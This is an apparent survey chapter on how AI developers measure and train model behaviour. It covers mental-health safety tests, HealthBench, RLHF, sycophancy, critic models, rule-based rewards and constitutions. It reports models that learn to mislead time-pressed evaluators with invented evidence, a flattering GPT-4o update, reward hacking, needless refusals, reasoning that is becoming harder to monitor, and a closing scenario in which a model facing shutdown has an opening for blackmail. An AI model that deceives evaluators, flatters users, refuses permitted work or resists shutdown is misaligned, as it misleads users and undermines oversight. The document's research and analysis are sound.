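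OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, trained the model on it, built the tests and reported the scores. Outsiders could not inspect the test conversations. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) complained on his blog that the next report gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests covered beyond the category names.

Some of the scores were also unstable. In the October report, the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers on emotional reliance 50.7% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published 16 days later, lists the same version at 68.8%. The company had warned that its new tests might change. The score for mental health, which covers delusions, psychosis and mania, changed much less, from 27.3% to 25.1%.

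### Whether the improvement lasted

GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, scored 88.3% on the same mental health test, compared with 94.4% for the October version of GPT-5. It still scored far higher than the August version. In a trial with real users, though, OpenAI saw a slight improvement on mental health, with low statistical confidence.

The results of such trials are hard to interpret because these conversations are rare. Suppose a trial covers a million messages, 100 of them with signs of psychosis or mania, and the model answers 10 of those badly. Chance alone would often move that count up or down by about three, so a real improvement of 30% would be hard to distinguish from chance. OpenAI acknowledges that its trials have wide error bars for this reason and says it continues measuring after launch.

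By early 2026 the company had added tests in which a simulated user keeps the conversation going and reacts to the model's answers. The simulated user can follow up on a mistake, which isn't possible with a fixed transcript because it tests only the next answer. In the mental health tests, GPT-5.1 Thinking gave acceptable answers 75.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did so 98.5% of the time.

Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the models that ChatGPT adopted in August, records a statistically significant drop in scores on simulated conversations about self-harm, from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers in its trial with real users and said it would investigate the difference. The simulated users may have been more challenging than real ones, or the trial may have been too small to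 detect the decline.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three kinds of simulated conversation. It also reported large gains on conversations that reveal a harmful intention only when read as a whole. The signs in these conversations are similar to the hints that a detector reading one message at a time would miss. In October, OpenAI added a test called MentalHealthBench in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

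OpenAI's *GPT-Live*, a report on models that talk with users aloud, gives scores on prompts chosen to be difficult. The main new model scored higher than the previous voice model on self-harm (96%, up from 89%), the same on mental health (90%), and lower on emotional reliance (82%, down from 88%).

### An outside evaluation

The broadest independent check came in August 2026 from Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations, with over a million messages, between users in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies, dating from May 2024 to July 2026. The evaluation covered 14 kinds of behaviour.

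Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, which supports OpenAI's account of general improvement. They still sometimes struggled with more ambiguous requests, such as fiction and roleplay about suicide. A novelist and a person at risk might ask for the same scene, so a model can't determine the right response from the prompt alone. Examples of people openly asking for help would teach a model little about how to handle such requests.

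Transluce needed help from AI companies to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real users seek mental health support, which made the simulated users more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how the chatbot apps differ from the programming interfaces that most evaluators test. Such help is hard to do without, because only the companies have enough real conversations to know what these rare ones look like.

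### The states' lawsuits

Courts will now hear claims about what happened to particular people, which averages and simulated tests do not settle. On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), Iowa's complaint alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents or friends. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' argument that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it. Florida had already sued in June.

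These allegations are unproven. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for younger users, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

A low failure rate would not be enough to answer the states' claims. OpenAI estimated a rate of 27 violations per million answers for GPT-5.4 Thinking on mental health, before any other safeguards. At that rate, a billion answers would contain 27,000 violations, though the rate doesn't show how many of those would harm someone.

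### HealthBench and medical questions

Medical questions are much more common than messages about psychosis, but they raise the same problem: most users and annotators can't tell whether an answer is safe. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has physicians state in advance what a good answer must contain. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop the benchmark's 5,000 realistic conversations and the rubrics for grading them.

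The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, or between nine and ten per conversation. A hypothetical rubric for a question about a feverish baby might require a question about the baby's age and an explanation of which symptoms need emergency care. GPT-4.1 grades the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that its grades matched physicians' grades about as closely as physicians' grades matched one another. Developers can therefore reuse the physicians' work to test every later model, and the benchmark's designers can choose how often emergencies appear.

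According to the survey, the best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower than the average. This gap matters because each person usually sees only one answer. Models were also still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

HealthBench scores rose quickly in 2025. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for its reasoning model o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored 0% and GPT-5 Thinking scored 46.2%.

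Later scores are not comparable with these, because OpenAI now adjusts scores for answer length. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion, even if a patient would find it harder to use. On HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7.

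The table gives adjusted scores from September 2026. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, where score differences between the best models are no longer a good measure of their ability. It recommends HealthBench Professional, whose scores better predicted improvement on other tests. Drawing on the company's announcement, The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 had already outscored physicians on the Professional version's tasks, even when the physicians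 had unlimited time and web access.

A model can score well overall and still have a weakness that matters in an emergency. GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% on HealthBench Consensus, up from 94.5% for GPT-5.2, and its overall HealthBench score hardly changed. But OpenAI found that it asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 and did worse when important information might be missing. OpenAI could detect this because physicians had written separate criteria for asking questions. An annotator choosing between two confident, well-written answers might not notice that neither included a question about the patient's age.

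## Long texts and code: answers that annotators misjudge

Even when preference data includes many questions about long documents and requests for code, along with good answers to them, annotators may lack the time or skill to check the answers. Training can then make the errors they tend to overlook more common, because it rewards the policy for any answer they approve.

### A test with timed evaluators

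In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on two tasks with known correct answers. The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems, each with about 34 tests that a correct program must pass.

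For the questions, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they approximated one. Because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

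They then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computing students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten for each program. Neither group knew whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF. The last column of the table covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
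|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first setting, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since readers used their full three minutes both times and students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

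### How wrong answers won approval

Before RLHF, a bad argument was often easy to spot, for example because it started in favour of answer A and ended in favour of B. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. In one answer about open-access journals, the trained model made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

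The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so students relied more on running their own tests. One program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

If two answers are equally wrong, annotators prefer the more convincing one, and training makes answers like it more likely. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less. They also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. This method had been almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the misleading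 programs.

### A dispute about the experiment

The size of these effects is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the policy had received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. They used GPT-4o to compare the short and full versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the short ones did not have enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

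They then corrected the setting that used the general reward model by switching to the newer Llama 3.1, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and having the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they cut the policy's passages short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. Even then, training did not raise the reward while lowering accuracy, so part of the original result probably depended on the older model or on its answering without reasoning first.

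The original team told the critics that it had limited the information deliberately, since busy people can't check long texts either. This fits the evaluators, who had three minutes, but it is a weaker reason for hiding most of the passage from the policy, which had to answer the question. The paper does not mention that the passage was cut.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three settings but did not retrain the programming model, and no people judged the new answers. The original code had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense programs. The human results still describe the models that the evaluators saw, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. They support the narrower claim that training mostly improves persuasion when the reward depends on how convincing an answer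 is but not on whether it is right. A developer could create these conditions by accident, for instance by having annotators judge contract summaries without giving them time to read the contracts.

### Time, model size and skill

A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words and takes about fifteen minutes to read, so evaluators could only search it for relevant parts. With more time they would surely have caught some errors, but OpenAI's experienced code reviewers, described below, took around fifty minutes per task and still missed many bugs.

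The models were small and often could not find the right answer, so persuading evaluators was the easier way to raise the reward. The corrected run suggests that a model able to do the task will often improve by doing it. But as models become more capable, people give them work that takes longer to check, so the same problem may reappear on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different skill, and they collected only right-or-wrong judgments. More detailed feedback might be harder to exploit.

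*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar gap between satisfaction and honesty when it tested a model as a shopping assistant before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers earned the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, but empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and technically true but misleading statements also became more common. This measure covers only the language of the answers, so it does not show how many people believed something false.

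### Confident mistakes

Overall ratings can fail to reflect factual errors, even in short answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5. A second group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt lowered it much less.

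The researchers then told models to write either cautiously or with authority, and checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style and knew what they were testing, but a gap of 22 points is hard to attribute to chance. Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay suggests they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers, which leaves little time for that.

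Annotators' general impressions of an answer also influenced the errors they marked. When Hosking and colleagues paired an answer with the wrong prompt, annotators marked more factual errors in it, although its facts were no less accurate. Asking annotators to score each kind of error separately therefore helps only if they can judge each kind independently.

Assertive answers also tended to receive higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2's chat model sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. This comparison is weak evidence about RLHF because the models differed in many other ways.

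### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, a product in daily use, that showed excessive sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update, which the company finished releasing on April 25, flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

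The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a change in how ChatGPT handled its memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher overall as long as users' ratings make up less than 40% of the total weight. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main reward is still higher for the frank one. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

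Before launch, the new version's scores on OpenAI's test sets looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI did not require a sycophancy test before launch, and it released the update based on the trial. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since said that such problems can block a launch.

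These ratings came from users. Unlike paid annotators, users have no guidelines and rate answers to their own messages, and many never rate anything. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but they doubt that much can be inferred from this about annotator feedback. The mechanism is still relevant to both, because in each case training raises a score based on people's approval. The trial also measured whether users liked the answers, so it was likely to reward the same flattery as the thumbs-up ratings.

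### How training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when preference training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. If training optimally balances reward against the KL penalty, it multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

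Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.1 higher than every correction. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and the model agrees 54% of the time. Halving β raises this to 76%. If the model initially agreed only 1% of the time, a β of 0.1 would raise that to 2.7%. The scoring error therefore affects a model less when it is reliable on the facts than when it is unreliable.

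The gap in scores comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average gap equals the average log-odds of choosing agreement, so strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Suppose annotators compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They choose agreement 60% of the time against nine of them and 1% of the time in the tenth comparison, where the agreeing answer is absurd. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the correction scores slightly higher on average.

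To see how often real reward models favour agreeing with a mistaken user, the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled new answers from an ordinary chat model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the prompts where the reward model favoured it, and rarer on the rest. The 30% to 40% figure does not apply to ordinary traffic, because the experiment concentrates on mistaken users.

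Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example with 0.1, subtracting 0.1 would keep agreement at 30%. They proved that the smallest penalty that prevents a rise in sycophancy does so with the least possible change to the trained policy, but they did not train a model with it. Developers would also need a program that detects when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees, and the policy could learn to exploit that program's errors.

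The reason annotators favour agreement is less certain. They may like a supportive tone, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters, bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Meta's annotators did both for Llama 2, as do ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up. A developer could test the conjecture by having different people judge the same answers.

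### Prompts with several good answers

Sometimes annotators disagree because both answers are good. Clinicians often disagreed about replies to people in distress, and annotators also disagree about responses to requests for a poem or an opinion. Most preference datasets record only one person's choice for each comparison. If 55 people in 100 would prefer answer A, the dataset may still record either answer as the clear winner. These choices average out over many similar comparisons, but a rare type of prompt may have too few comparisons to average out.

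Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested a popular open reward model on 150 pairs of answers. Three annotators estimated how ten people would divide between the two answers in each pair. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but only at 0.57 when it had several. On prompts with several good answers from datasets the reward model had not trained on, the correlation fell to 0.25, though there were just 34 such pairs. The researchers also expected poor predictions when the two answers were paraphrases of each other, but the correlation was almost the same as for clearly different answers.

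To reduce the problem, the researchers had Llama 3 70B vote ten times on each training pair. They used the votes to set a margin like the one in Llama 2's reward training, ranging from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, with 0.6 for an 8–2 vote. The reward model then learned to score answers closer together when the votes were divided. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and on the unfamiliar ones from 0.25 to 0.38. It stayed at 0.80 where only one answer was correct. Ten votes from one language model may not reflect how ten people would disagree, so the method can still misrepresent minority views.

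### An AI critic for annotators

When there is a correct verdict on an answer, developers can help annotators find it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reads a question and an answer and writes comments on possible mistakes.

The researchers trained the critic model with RLHF. They first paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew what the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found them. A version trained only on unaltered code did much worse, perhaps because annotators agreed less about which critiques were good.

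CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the workforce that supplied ChatGPT's training data and had a median of five years' experience with Python. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people making fewer comments, not knowing particular software libraries and facing bugs that were hard to find.

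CriticGPT also found problems with answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first annotator had called flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second annotator who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second annotators did so only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

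CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone and made fewer false complaints than the model alone, though still more than unaided people. Contractors often deleted the model's comments but seldom added their own. Longer critiques listed more real bugs but also more false ones, and the researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

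McAleese and colleagues did not train a chat model on the assisted judgements, so the benefit for RLHF is still an assumption. They point out that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own, and a reward model learns consistent errors more easily than scattered ones.

### When annotators trust the helper too much

Later experiments have found that annotators often accept an AI assistant's mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation can lead people to defer to the assistant every time, which would make asking them pointless. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help with checking facts. Raters who saw the model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse on the model's mistakes than raters with no help. Showing raters a debate or only search results avoided this harm, but it also didn't help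 them when the model was right. They may have ignored what they were shown.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, where human judgement should be most useful. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% when it was not.

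*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight datasets relevant to safety. People and models made different mistakes, so combining their judgements could in principle be more accurate than using either alone. But people with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose. Merging separate human and AI judgements improved little, on average, on the better of the two.

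Preference data can therefore become more accurate on average while getting worse for one type of instruction. If the helper is wrong about that type and annotators follow it, they no longer provide an independent check. A developer can look for this by giving some annotators no help, or by planting known errors in the answers and counting how many each group finds.

OpenAI has moved towards automatic review anyway because models write so much code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that the volume quickly exceeds what people can check thoroughly. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz said that a model reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI and that 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. The reviewer does much better when it can read the whole codebase and not just the change, much as full passages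 helped in the corrected QuALITY run. Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks. Positive reactions are weak evidence on either risk, because developers can't react to bugs the reviewer misses.

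## Rule-based rewards and constitutions: written rules in place of comparisons

Collecting more comparisons can't correct a mistake that annotators share. A developer can instead write rules for how the model should behave and have a second model grade answers against them. Researchers call this AI feedback because a model supplies the grades or comparisons instead of annotators. Written rules can apply to prompts that no annotator has seen. Laboratories have used them mostly for safety, where a company usually already has a policy and ordinary comparisons include few relevant prompts.

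### A hotline for the wrong country

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a shared mistake from work at OpenAI. When annotators ranked answers to requests about self-harm, some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The researchers explain that annotators fall back on their own assumptions when instructions leave something open. A reward model trained on such rankings could learn to prefer the US number for everyone.

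Mu and colleagues call relabelling expensive and slow, but they give no price. In their main experiment, annotators rated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, around 600 of which called for a careful refusal about self-harm. If each prompt takes fifteen minutes, at the $20 an hour assumed earlier for a general annotator, redoing the self-harm prompts would cost roughly $3,000 and redoing the whole set roughly $33,500.

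Wages would therefore be a small part of the cost. The developer would also have to rewrite the guidelines, wait for new labels, and retrain the reward model and the policy. Often the fault shows up only at the end of that process. With written rules, someone would still have to notice the problem, but the developer could then add a line about matching the hotline to the user's country, and the grader would apply it to every later answer.

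### From a policy to true-or-false statements

OpenAI's method, Rule-Based Rewards, starts from two written policies. A content policy sorts requests into categories. The version in the experiment covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy then assigns each category one of three responses:

- A hard refusal apologises briefly and says that the model can't help.
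- A soft refusal, used for self-harm, acknowledges the person's emotional state but declines to give methods.
- Compliance means helping fully, including with harmless requests on dark subjects, such as a story in which a character dies by suicide.

The researchers break each kind of response into propositions, short statements that are true or false of an answer. Examples are that the answer contains a brief apology, that it criticises the user's values, or that it supplies at least part of what the user asked for. They found that language models judge these narrow questions more accurately than they apply a whole policy at once.

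Rules then rank the combinations. When a request calls for a hard refusal, the ideal response apologizes briefly and refuses clearly without criticizing the user. A refusal that scolds the user ranks lower, and an answer with forbidden content ranks last.

A grader model reads the prompt and the answer and responds yes or no to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes the grade. To tune the grader's instructions, the researchers labelled 518 answers by hand. The largest grader they tried was right 93.6% of the time on these answers, and the smallest 43.8%.

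### Combining the grades with a preference score

During reinforcement learning, the policy receives

total reward = preference score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ.

Each φ is a grade and each w is its weight. There are 18 to 23 grades, depending on the response the policy calls for, and a few summarise several propositions. The preference score comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, none of which involve unsafe requests.

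To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt: an ideal one, two flawed ones and one that was unacceptable. A program then adjusted the weights to minimise, over pairs of these answers,

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer).

The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose a user asks how to burgle a house, and the weights are 1.5 for refusing, −1.5 for scolding and −3 for forbidden content. If the grader assigns every grade with certainty, three invented answers would score as follows.

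| Answer | Preference score | From the rules | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to do it | 2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Declines politely | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Declines and scolds the user | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The preference score alone would rank the burglary instructions first. The total score ranks the polite refusal first and the instructions last, with gaps of more than 1, so the loss is zero. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

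### Fewer needless refusals and more unsafe answers

Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first learned from helpfulness data alone. The second also learned from the human safety ratings, which came from annotators who had labelled similar prompts for months. The third used the rules. Members of the research team then judged the models' answers to about 350 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which the rule grader judged answers to 790 WildChat prompts that a moderation tool had flagged as unsafe.

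| Training | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals | Unsafe answers to flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| With human safety ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| With rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The rules removed most of the needless refusals but let through more unsafe answers than human feedback did. The rules have the higher F1 score, 97.1 to 91.7, because F1 combines the two measures and gives both kinds of error equal weight. A developer who considers one percentage point of unsafe answers worse than about 4.5 points of needless refusals would choose the model trained on human ratings.

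Most of the needless refusals seem to have come from a small group of difficult prompts. The human evaluation included 198 harmless questions from XSTest, a public test with questions such as how to kill a Python process. In an automatic test on the same questions, the human-feedback model refused 4.5%. To reach 15.3% overall, it must have refused about 40% of the other 85 safe prompts, which were real requests that a moderation tool had flagged but the evaluators thought fine to answer. For the model trained with rules, the same estimate is under 10%. Both estimates are rough because they mix human and automatic grading.

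The first version of the human-feedback model had refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the safe prompts in its training data had a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to cause the failure. The researchers swapped a refusal into the poor answers for every safe prompt and retrained the model. Further changes might have narrowed the gap with the rule-based model, so the experiment does not show the best that human feedback could do.

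Rule-based training also needed a suitable mix of prompts. The model's soft refusals were poor with the original mix and improved when the researchers raised the number of self-harm prompts from about a quarter of the number of safe prompts to roughly the same number. The system also has to choose the right rules for each prompt, and people disagreed with 15% of its decisions that a prompt was safe to answer. If it chooses the wrong rules, the grader can judge every proposition correctly and still reward the wrong response.

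### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had published a more general version of the idea two years earlier. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model to avoid harm without human labels of which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles for each of two training stages and called the collection a constitution.

The first stage produces example answers. A model trained only to be helpful responds to a prompt designed to provoke harm, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. A program then picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise and rewrite its answer. For the wifi request, the model recommends an app, criticises that answer as an invasion of privacy, and then advises against breaking in. After four rounds on each prompt, the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

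In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model reads both, along with a randomly chosen principle, and picks the less harmful answer. Its probabilities become the label, so a pair might count as 70% for one answer and 30% for the other. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, all from people, then used it for reinforcement learning. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model generated the rest from examples.

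Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained with human labels for both qualities. The older model often gave evasive replies, while the new one usually explained its objection. But when Anthropic collected the older labels, it asked workers only about harm, which probably rewarded evasion. For the final test, it told them to prefer an explanation when two answers were equally harmless, so part of the new model's lead may come from the changed instructions.

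Too much training led to reward hacking, in which the model became harsh or added stock phrases telling users they were valued and cared for. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though Bai and colleagues judged this by reading samples. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as choosing the less harmful answer leaves the grader too much discretion, so they made their own propositions narrow.

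### Deliberative alignment

In both methods, the rules determine the rewards, and the model has to infer the policy from those rewards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the policy text itself to o1 and the company's other early reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data. It then places the relevant part of its safety policy before each prompt, and the model draws on the policy to write its reasoning and an answer. A reward model that is also given the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI removes the policy text from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so the model must learn to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score its answers.

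In one published example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher and asks for an untraceable way to pay for a website so that the police can't find them. The model decodes the message, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses. This can work even if no annotator has compared answers to coded requests, provided the model can decode the message and recall the rule.

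OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to get around its safety training better than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. It also reports strong generalisation to unfamiliar safety problems. But o1 was a different kind of model that reasoned before it answered, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning the policy.

Written reasoning also lets a developer see which rule a model applied, but this check is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

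### What the laboratories report using in 2026

Anthropic's constitution has grown into a 20,000-word document about Claude's values and character. The company uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). The constitution's first priority is that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. Anthropic can also add guidelines on particular subjects, such as medical advice and cybersecurity.

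Anthropic now uses the text of its constitution directly in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) lists three steps in the company's current process: training on documents that discuss or illustrate the constitution, fine-tuning on careful answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied settings. Like deliberative alignment, this process gives the model the reasons for a rule as well as rewards based on it.

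OpenAI said in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4 and planned to continue. It also used its taxonomies of sensitive conversations to train GPT-5. In 2026 it tested GPT-5.4 Thinking against written policies, but these do not necessarily have the same role in training.

### Teaching a model to give ethical advice

Anthropic's work directly tests whether principles cover more than cases do. Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenes where they worked as a company's agent. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail.

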